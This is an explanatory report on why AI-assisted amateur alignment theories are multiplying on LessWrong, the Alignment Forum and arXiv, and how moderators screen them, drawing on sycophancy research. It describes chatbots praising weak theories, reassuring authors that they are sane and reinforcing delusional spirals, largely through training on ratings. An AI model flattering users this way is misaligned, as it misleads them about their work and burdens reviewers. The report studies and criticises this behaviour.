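# AI-assisted amateur theories in AI alignment: why they multiply and how the field screens them

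## What is being submitted, and why alignment receives so much of it

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them safe as they grow more capable. Much of the current work concerns large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text to write and converse. Since 2025, the forums and archives that host alignment research have received a growing number of ambitious theories that people developed in conversation with a chatbot. Most of these people are amateurs, meaning they have no post, training or accepted work in the field. Their amateur status doesn't determine whether their ideas are right. Many of the texts are grand frameworks that claim to solve or recast the whole field, usually in a new vocabulary and with few tests.

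The people who run these venues cannot read every such text closely, and they can tell little about an idea from prose that an LLM has polished. Whether they can screen the texts without rejecting an outsider who is right depends partly on what people submit and where.

### Where alignment research appears

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for the field, describe alignment research as scattered across traditional journals, machine-learning conferences, workshops, preprints and internet forums, with no canonical destination. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, arranges some 800 links based on a review of every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, though few surveys of an established science would give a web forum that standing.

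LessWrong is the oldest of the forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded it in 2009 for readers of his blog posts. According to the site's guide for new users, one of his motives was to help people think about AI. Moderators check a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. In a message to first-time posters, LessWrong compares the post to a university application and warns that the standard for writing about AI is particularly high.

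The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for established researchers. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members post directly. Other people's submissions appear on LessWrong while they wait up to three days for review. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. A moderator there checks each new user's first post or comment, and later ones are approved automatically.

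This kind of check is called moderation. It can happen before or after a text appears, and it is much lighter than peer review, in which specialists read the work closely and advise whether to publish it. Moderation is also used by arXiv, which holds nearly three million preprints, papers that authors post publicly before peer review. A newcomer to a subject area needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author, and volunteer moderators with doctorates then check that the paper fits the subject and meets basic scholarly standards. Until January 2026, newcomers could use an institutional email address instead of an endorsement, according to arXiv's *Latest news* page.

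Conferences and journals use peer review and take longer. For the alignment track of its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took full papers until 1 August 2025, sent a first round of rejections on 12 September and announced final decisions on 8 November, according to its *AI Alignment Timetable for Authors*. The Alignment Journal started in 2026 with invited submissions and planned to open to everyone in October. Its editors decline unsuitable work without review and send the rest to specialists. They also require papers to be on arXiv or one of a few similar servers already, so an outsider usually has to get past a preprint server's moderators first.

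The forums are the obvious place to start for someone with a theory and no colleagues, because posting is free and requires no endorsement, and posters get a response within days.

### The typical submission

In July 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon described, in a running thread of short notes called *Raemon's Shortform*, a kind of post that had started to arrive daily. The posters presented themselves as case studies and said they had discovered an "emergent, recursive" process while talking to an LLM. Their evidence was usually a transcript in which they had prompted the model into playing an AI that was becoming aware. Raemon asked whether someone could write a standard reply.

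Mills (2025), in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, responded to the request with a guide for people who write these theories. It opens with a list of experiences they may recognise. The chatbot has chosen a name for itself, often "Nova", and expressed gratitude for its new identity. User and chatbot have found a "novel paradigm or framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion". The chatbot says it wants to share the discovery and may have recommended LessWrong by name. A much more ordinary item describes a user who had worked on a hard problem for years and finally solved it with the chatbot's help and encouragement. A scientist might describe real progress in the same words, which is part of why these writers find it hard to see themselves in the guide.

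A second guide followed in September from a forum user, eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. It concerns supposed discoveries in any field, with physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography and consciousness as the likeliest, often several of them in combination. The signs that eggsyntax lists are these:

- An LLM has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of the user switched on.
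- The LLM has done part of the work, such as writing code or putting the idea into mathematical terms.
- The author has published no peer-reviewed research in the area.
- The text contains words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence", along with terms of the author's own making.
- The LLM has praised the author as well as the idea, given assurances that the author is not crazy, or treated the author's doubts as a sign that the breakthrough is valid.

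The praise in the last item is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the merits. Mills attributes this largely to training that rewards replies people like. When an author's doubts count as confirmation, the author has no way to find out that the idea is wrong, so this sign seems more informative than any of the vocabulary.

Both lists come from people who had seen many such texts, but neither is based on a count. Neither guide compares the rejected posts with good first posts by newcomers, so we can't tell from them how often a sound paper would match. Some would, because recursion and emergence are standard terms in computer science and physics, and every newcomer lacks earlier publications. eggsyntax uses the list only as a reason for authors to run a reality check before publishing.

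The signs have also gone out of date. About eight months after the first note, Raemon reported far fewer awakenings and more texts that looked like ordinary machine-learning research. In these, the author and ChatGPT had spent months on experiments such as ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes. A moderator who had learned in 2025 to look for "fractal" and "coherence" would have caught few of the ablation studies. The authors often said that they were not experts, had a degree in something else and had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The texts sounded plausible at a glance but rarely explained why the result should interest anyone, and the moderators disagreed about a couple of them. Later still, some users wrote that Claude had told them it needed to speak to its creators, and they usually attached a philosophical treatise.

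### Why alignment is exposed

Physics and mathematics are also on eggsyntax's list, and some of the load comes from AI as a topic, whatever the field. Cohen (2026), the director of the social-science preprint server SocArXiv, reports that in November 2025 the server stopped taking most papers on AI, including theories about its future, for about three months to relieve its moderators. But several features of alignment make a plausible theory unusually easy to write and hard to dismiss.

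Alignment is a young field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosophical arguments of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The AI Alignment Forum called the field "pre-paradigmatic" in 2021, a term from the philosophy of science for a discipline whose members do not yet share basic methods and standards. A new theory in physics has to reproduce the successes of the old one, but alignment research programmes still disagree about what the problem is, so a proposal to recast everything looks less strange there. Specialists also lack a common vocabulary, which makes an outsider's invented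 terms a weaker warning sign than they would be in chemistry. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for a shared vocabulary and warns that rapid growth could fragment the field.

There is also little agreement on methods, though the direct evidence for this is slight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot, too small to characterise the field, in which one researcher coded ten alignment papers for good practice. The papers usually admitted their limitations in prose but rarely stated their uncertainty in a structured form. None of those on training from human feedback or on the internal workings of models tested the worst case. Alignment does have some standards, since others can rerun experiments and check proofs. The lack of agreed methods mainly affects conceptual theory, which is also what the forums want. When the Alignment Forum polled 34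 of its early users on what they hoped to read, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5, slightly above new machine-learning research at 4.2. A rule against speculative frameworks would therefore exclude some of the work that regular users come to read.

The Alignment Forum's founders chose open publication because they preferred immediate posting and ratings by many readers to the journal system. They noted that many people without institutional ties had already contributed through LessWrong. The field's history also encourages outsiders. LessWrong, one of the field's main venues, grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. He founded the site but is self-taught and attended neither high school nor university, so a credentials requirement would have excluded him. Mills tells rejected authors that new writers still "come out of nowhere" and make their names there.

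The field's youth and openness predate chatbots, however, so they can explain why the theories are about alignment but not why so many began to arrive in 2025. The subject matter better explains the timing. Someone with a theory of machine minds, unlike someone with a theory of dark matter, can question the thing they are theorizing about and get an eloquent answer. The chatbot then serves as co-author, object of study and source of evidence, and the transcript looks like data. Mills's explanation is that models are extremely good at inferring from a few cues what a user hopes to hear, so leading questions produce the answers the user wanted. If Mills is right, the transcript is mostly evidence about the prompts.

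The questions behind these submissions can be serious. In the comments under Mills's guide, a researcher at AE Studio described unpublished experiments in which suppressing a model's internal features related to deception made it more likely to affirm that it had experiences, and activating them made it deny this. Mills replied that whether AI systems are conscious is still an open question, and that the guide disputes only the idea that a special conversation with one user wakes them up. The typical submission reports what a model said, without intervening inside the model and comparing the results as the AE Studio researcher did.

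Chatbots may also send authors to these forums. One user who replied to Raemon spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material. All of them suggested LessWrong, and ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. The test covered only a handful of conversations, some from an account that had mentioned LessWrong before. If chatbots generally do this, LessWrong's submissions make such theories look more common among its own readers than they are, because chatbots also send authors there from elsewhere.

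Few people are qualified to review alignment theories, so each submission takes up more of the available reviewing time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Most respondents were unfamiliar with basic alignment ideas such as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check directly. The safety researchers in the sample knew those ideas but were weaker on difficult machine-learning concepts, though this comparison is shaky because they numbered only about ten (9% of respondents). The finding about respondents as a whole is firmer, and it means that a moderator cannot simply forward a strange alignment theory to a computer science professor.

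### Four things in one queue

A false theory needs a counterargument, a badly written one needs an editor, AI-written text needs disclosure, and a user in mental distress needs help from other people. Moderators see all of these problems in the same queue, sometimes in the same post, and can easily treat one as proof of another. LessWrong's reasons for rejecting posts have included that the author seems to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap", which is a guess about a person's situation, and that an LLM wrote much of the text, which is a judgment about the text's origin. A post could receive both labels and still contain a correct idea.

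New ideas are usually wrong, as eggsyntax points out, and professionals produce plenty of false theories. Many of the submissions have a different defect, which eggsyntax describes in a reply to a critic. They are sets of fuzzy claims in imprecise terms, from which no concrete prediction follows. Nobody can show such a theory to be false until its author makes a definite claim.

A badly written theory may be right, since its author may be a poor writer or may be working in a second language. Mills thought in 2025 that readers on LessWrong forgave broken English more readily than an LLM's style. Good prose can also make a weak theory look better than it is. The EA Forum (2026), explaining its policy on LLMs, describes posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. Clear and orderly writing used to take effort, so a reader could treat it as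 rough evidence that the author had thought the matter through, but an LLM can now produce it without that effort.

**AI-written text** is defined by who or what produced the words. Mills argues that a paper written with a flattering chatbot "reads the same" whether the idea is valuable or worthless. The style isn't evidence against the idea, but it removes clues that readers would otherwise use to judge it. The EA Forum's list of recommended uses includes passing a draft back and forth with an LLM until it turns out well. A commenter in Raemon's thread first argued that "AI-written" and "good" were separate dimensions, and posted an LLM's version of the argument to show how well it could do. On rereading it closely, the commenter found it much emptier than it had seemed and conceded that AI authorship was a usable proxy for low quality, though probably not for long.

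**Mental distress** concerns the author, not the text. Mills quotes a Reddit user who had about a week and a half of psychosis after a short period of intense chatbot use, despite having no personal or family history of mental illness. Mills expects very few readers to be at risk of anything like that and treats overrating one's own ideas as far more common. The delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false belief, falls between the two. Raemon's early notes did not distinguish these effects and referred to "AI-psychosis'd people". A later note in the thread uses the milder term "AI mania" instead and distinguishes overuse, "epistemic capture", which includes sycophancy and leaving one's thinking to the model, and "relational capture", which includes being seduced by it. According to that note, most people probably have mild forms of each.

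## How large the flood is and who sends it

No public statistic counts amateur theories of alignment separately. arXiv counts papers, forum readers have counted posts, and the makers of detection software count texts that look AI-written, but the share written by amateurs is unknown in each case. That share matters because rules aimed at amateurs will relieve moderators only if amateurs write a large part of what moderators review.

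### What arXiv's totals measure

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own figures in Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). In September 2026, its staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October despite a new cap on how many each person may send, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

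Submissions doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints who opposes the cap, argues that the first doubling was the preprint model working, since it happened before anyone worried about AI agents writing papers. The long-term record supports this. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that arXiv's monthly submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades, which doubles them roughly every eight years. The second doubling broke from that trend, and from January to September 2026 submissions were 28 to 34% above the level extrapolated from it.

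arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), describes the count as new submissions received each month, which sounds like everything that authors send in. The arithmetic on the page suggests otherwise. In March 2026 the running total of submissions fell short of the number of articles available on arXiv by exactly 2,431, which is the number that arXiv had migrated from elsewhere. Rejected papers never become available, so they seem to be missing from the count. Contaldi's search of arXiv's database for September 2026 points the same way, with 39,267 papers against the official 40,363. If this reading is right, the headline totals mostly measure papers that got past the moderators, and an amateur theory that arXiv turned away doesn't appear in them at all. The tickets may track the moderators' workload better, though some presumably concern ordinary requests for help.

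The most alarming figure comes from Avasthi, who writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, gives the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole. Neither claim fits Contaldi's counts, in which computer science grew by about 65% over two years and cs.AI roughly doubled. Contaldi includes papers that list cs.AI only as a secondary category, so a count of papers filed mainly under cs.AI could have grown faster. Until someone reconciles the figures, it is safer to say that cs.AI submissions at least doubled.

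### Who is behind the growth

AI research was booming anyway, so even a sixfold rise in cs.AI papers would not show that amateurs had arrived. arXiv has no category for alignment, so alignment papers are filed with other AI papers. Contaldi finds two changes in arXiv's growth rate since the pandemic. The first dates from mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and came from the expansion of AI research. Outside computer science, growth stayed at 8% a year until late 2025. The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could work through a long research task with little supervision. It is largest in mathematics and statistics and absent from cs.AI, which ran about 5% below its very steep trend, so the record months of 2026 are little evidence about alignment.

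When arXiv announced the cap, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Gault reports that arXiv also complained of thin, narrow papers, dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Professional researchers have long split studies this way, while amateurs with a single theory of everything seldom have a study to split.

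Prolific authors explain less of the volume than Dietterich's statement might suggest, at least in mathematics. Contaldi compared September 2025 with September 2026, leaving out papers also listed under computer science, and split the growth using an identity: the number of papers equals the number of authors times papers per author, divided by authors per paper. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203 and distinct authors from 8,267 to 13,536. Papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, while authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of authors accounts for 67% of the growth, higher output for 18% and smaller teams for 15%. Dietterich may still be right about the moderators' time, since a few people can send a large share of the bad papers without sending a large share of the total.

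The extra 5,000 or so authors could include many amateurs, but Contaldi's data can't show how many. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for computer science because it traces authors' earlier publications through other databases. It attributes about 99% of the growth in computer-science papers between 2022 and 2025 to a larger number of authors, if coauthors share the credit for each paper equally. But roughly three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer-science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so most were not new to research.

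The yearly number of entrants with no earlier record rose about 21-fold between 2010 and 2024, while the number who had already published in computer science rose sevenfold. Entrants with no record include beginning doctoral students, who usually publish with a supervisor. Li and colleagues also found that, among people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, 158,870 had an experienced coauthor and 15,331 belonged to teams made up entirely of newcomers. The second group, about 9% of the total, would include amateurs working alone, along with unsupervised students and researchers arriving from other fields. This count predates the spread of chatbots, and the share may well be higher now.

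Solo papers are a more recent clue, because an amateur who works only with a chatbot is listed as a single author. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the single-author share of arXiv papers fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, against 11.1% a year earlier. Contaldi found the same shift even in quantitative biology, where solo papers rose by 44% in the first nine months of 2026 while total output fell by 3.4%.

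A professional who replaces coauthors with an AI model also becomes a single author. Contaldi's own paper, for example, lists one author, but Claude retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours under Contaldi's direction. As Contaldi notes, arXiv's public metadata include neither an author's career stage nor the account that submitted the paper. None of these studies separates authors by affiliation. arXiv's internal records of who registered with an institutional email address would be a better guide, but imperfect, since students have such addresses and some serious independent researchers do not.

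### Counts from the forums

The figures for the forums are much rougher. Raemon noted in July 2025 that posts about awakened chatbots had begun to arrive daily on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, a daily reader complained of perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them long, vaguely titled and by brand-new users. The reader thought most of the long posts without upvotes were entirely AI-generated and suspected that bots were signing up and posting by themselves. If that suspicion is correct, some of these posts don't come from amateurs.

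Other AI-assisted posts come from people who aren't new to the community. One member who objected to the complaint had identified with the community for about six years and worked more than 60 hours a week. This member often developed an idea over several rounds with Claude or ChatGPT because otherwise it wouldn't have been written up. A reader who skims the day's titles for signs of AI could easily group such a post with those by newcomers.

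A user searched LessWrong's public page of rejected posts for the reason "LLM Writing" and found that moderators had applied it by hand about 12 times in six months, while the vast majority of rejections were automatic. Since the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone, the user estimated that moderators rejected under 1% of posts by hand for this reason. That is a reasonable estimate of how often moderators have to make the judgment themselves, but it doesn't measure the flood, because the automatic filter stops most of it first. A count based on the stated reason would also include a professional's AI-written essay and miss a grand framework written without AI.

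### What an AI-text detector can establish

Software makes most of these rejections, so its errors matter. An AI-text detector estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote. Its developers validate it on papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they treat as human-written, and on text that an LLM wrote or rewrote. They measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and recall, which is the share of AI texts that it catches. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but the detector then misses more AI text.

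unslop (2026), which makes a detector, set its threshold so that it flagged exactly 0.4% of arXiv papers from 2021 and 2022. At that false-positive rate, by the company's own figures, the detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text. unslop then scored the full text of 12,750 papers and flagged about a third of the new ones. Taken at face value, the two rates imply that AI wrote nearer 39% of new papers, since the detector misses 15% of AI text, and that fewer than one flag in a hundred is wrong. Full text matters here, because unslop has seen a paper score under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its body.

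An average of 0.4% can hide a much higher rate for some authors. If all the false flags fell on a tenth of the authors, that tenth would face a rate of 4%. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers, and Krishna and colleagues showed that paraphrasing evades them. Contaldi, who avoided detectors altogether, cites both papers, though their results may not hold for current software. Contaldi objects more generally that detectors drift as models change and authors adapt. Testing a detector on papers from 2021 can't show how it treats someone who has since picked up an LLM's phrases from reading its prose. Error rates on arXiv papers also may not carry over to forum posts, which are usually shorter and less formal.

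In this validation, the developers label each test text by its origin and don't assess whether it is correct. Even a detector that made no errors would therefore flag a sound analysis drafted by Claude and pass a false proof written by a person. Determining whether AI-written papers also tend to be weaker requires a separate measure of quality.

### Output and prose after LLMs

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which serves biology. They trained a detector on the difference in wording between abstracts from before 2023 and versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs from the first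 abstract that crossed a threshold, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

After adoption, output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If these estimates are right, part of the extra volume comes from trained researchers who previously lost time to writing in a second language.

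The size of the gain is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object to how the study dates adoption. If each abstract has a probability p of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of n abstracts crosses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, an author who submits one paper in a month has a 10% chance of being labelled an "adopter" that month, and an author who submits four has a 34% chance. Authors therefore tend to be labelled adopters in productive months, and their output can seem to rise afterwards even if LLMs have no effect. Renault and colleagues produced such a rise in a simulation in which LLMs had no effect, and found a similar pattern in the real data when they flagged papers at random.

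A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), argues that these placebo tests exaggerate the problem. The random flags also favour productive authors, so real adopters are over-represented by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 among the people flagged, and the placebo result includes some of the real effect. This weakens the placebo tests but not the simulation. Another reason for caution is that arXiv's totals outside computer science kept growing at the usual 8% a year until late 2025, as Contaldi found. Any gain among adopters was therefore either too small to show in the totals or offset by lower output from other authors.

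The study's finding on prose comes from comparing papers with one another, so it does not depend on when anyone adopted an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues measured each abstract's complexity with an inverted Flesch Reading Ease score, which rises with longer sentences and more syllables per word. They measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers in all three repositories. The researchers found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores in place of publication. Promotional language showed the same pattern.

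Mathijs De Vaan, one of the study's leaders, describes the result in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* as lower-quality articles "that look really good on the outside". The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the study measured long sentences and long words, which many editors would cut. It did not test clear organisation or correct grammar, which are probably what a chatbot adds most to an amateur's draft. Publication by mid-2024 is also a rough proxy for the quality of papers posted in 2023 or later, particularly in fields with slow journals. Still, the same reversal appeared in three repositories and a set of expert reviews, which is good evidence that impressive prose is no longer a safe way to judge a paper's quality.

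Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors who lose that shortcut to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution, which an amateur with a sound idea lacks. This would cancel some of the benefit that LLMs bring to people outside the established centres.

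## Why a chatbot praises a weak theory

People who develop a theory with a chatbot have usually heard the chatbot's opinion of it before any moderator sees it, and that opinion tends to be enthusiastic. Mills's explanation is that training rewards pleasing replies and that models infer what each user hopes to hear. Research broadly supports this, with qualifications about where the ratings used in training favour agreement.

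The praise may not be causing the growth in submissions. An author may have believed in the theory for years and needed the chatbot only to write it up.

### How ratings turn into agreement

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model that predicts how a text continues. Developers then train it on example answers and usually also on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. The chatbot can therefore pick up any bias that the raters share.

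Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants commented more warmly on the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more coldly when the user claimed to dislike it. Someone who pastes in a theory and says they have worked on it for months gives the same kind of cue.

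Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored a well-explained correction above a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time, and a plausible new theory is more like these misconceptions than like an obvious mistake.

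Training can enlarge a small bias of this kind, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving answer y by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Let p be the base model's chance of endorsing a user's false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for endorsing and correcting answers. Then

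odds of endorsing after training = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀.

Suppose endorsements get twice the average multiplier of other responses. Training would then raise the rate at which a model endorses the belief from 30% to 46%, or from 1% to only 2%. Training therefore adds little sycophancy where the base model is already sure of the answer.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the user more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the overall effect of preference training depends on which questions people ask.

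Raters also favor agreement less than the usual account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the gap was often largest where the user was right. Raters who prefer a "yes" in such cases are judging correctly, but a model could still learn from their ratings that agreement is rewarded in general.

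Replacing human raters with AI raters doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the supportiveness guide rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on each of the guides for 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Unwarranted agreement was about 3 points more common than after training on guides for the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, unwarranted agreement rose for some and fell for others, so the harm seems to depend on which answers the guide rewards.

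Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished assistant. Every base model leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had asserted, and leaned further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. An amateur's chat often contains both situations, since the author first asserts the theory and later disputes the model's criticisms.

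Developers can't simply train a model to ignore its user's beliefs, because the user may be right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving the user's belief more weight than it deserves as evidence. Sycophancy partly relies on the same internal components as useful updating, so suppressing it may damage useful updating too.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

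Users also act as raters when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated chatbot uncritically praised virtually any idea, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

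The company's fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory of earlier chats increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The update did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because people in a small trial liked it.

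Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up immediately, but the harm may come weeks later, when a forum rejects their theory. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that user ratings can produce flattery in a mass-market product. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update was also live for only about four days, so it can't alone explain the posts that were reaching LessWrong daily in July.

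### How the model picks up what a user wants

Training rewards answers that suit the person asking, which favours models that infer what that person wants. Praise tailored in this way is harder to discount than praise given to everyone. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted models to describe what the user wanted. On requests for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". The researchers then found directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a weaker link between assumptions and validation, in four of the five model versions tested.

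These assumptions are often wrong. When Cheng and colleagues showed people statements that implicitly sought reassurance, 94% expected the speaker to be seeking reassurance or comfort if the listener was human, but only 58% if it was an AI. An amateur who asks whether a theory holds up may really want to know. But changing the assumptions had little effect on factual questions, so they explain the warmth of a reply better than its factual errors.

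Long chats give a model more cues. Cheng and colleagues examined eight transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who had suffered delusional spirals. The inferred need for support and belonging grew over the conversation for GPT-4o and Gemini but shrank for a Llama model, perhaps because that model handles long texts badly.

A chatbot's memory can carry the cues into a new chat, a risk *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, and unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, though by very different amounts. A long run of unrelated science and coding questions slightly lowered it, so length alone is not the cause. Those profiles described invented people, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real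 chats from 38 people. Memory profiles based on those chats increased agreement in three of five models and made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. An author who opens a new chat for a second opinion may therefore get a reply shaped by a stored note that they are an independent researcher with a theory of alignment. This supports eggsyntax's advice to distrust a confirmation from a chatbot with its memory switched on.

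### Why a theory is more exposed than a sum

Developers can compare a sum with the known answer, run a program against tests and verify a formal proof with a proof checker, so training on these tasks doesn't reward a model for agreeing with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the checker is faulty. No checker exists for whether a framework is a promising approach to alignment, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, Mills makes the same distinction between factual domains, where training can reward the correct answer, and "fuzzy humanistic questions", where it rewards whatever people like.

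The answers to many factual questions appear thousands of times in a base model's training data, but the model has no settled answer about a theory that someone invented last week. By the formula above, this is when a biased reward changes behaviour most.

Grand frameworks often mix content that can be tested with content that can't. The code may run and the algebra may be correct, because models are good at this kind of work, which is checked during training. But no test covers the step from the equations to the claim that they solve alignment. An author who has verified the code and algebra can easily trust the chatbot's verdict on the whole theory just as much.

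According to Mills, asking a chatbot for harsher comments is a poor remedy because a prompt such as "brutally honest" makes it attack everything. Its criticism is useful only if it responds differently to good theories and bad ones.

### What three compliments are worth

Suppose that 1% of new theories are right. An honest critic praises 80% of the right theories and 10% of the wrong ones, while a flatterer praises 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A user asks for three opinions, receives praise each time and treats the three opinions as independent.

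By Bayes's rule, each compliment multiplies the odds that the theory is right by the rate of praise for good theories divided by the rate for bad ones. For the honest critic, this factor is 0.80/0.10 = 8, so three compliments multiply the odds by 512, from 1:99 to about 5:1, or a probability of 84%. For the flatterer, the factor is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so three compliments multiply the odds by only 1.18 and raise the probability from 1% to about 1.2%. Someone who mistakes the flatterer for the honest critic will put that probability at 84%.

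The same result in numbers of theories, for 1,000 theories of which 10 are right:

| | Honest critic | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Right theories praised three times | about 5 | about 9 |
| Wrong theories praised three times | about 1 | about 722 |
| Share of thrice-praised theories that are right | 84% | 1.2% |

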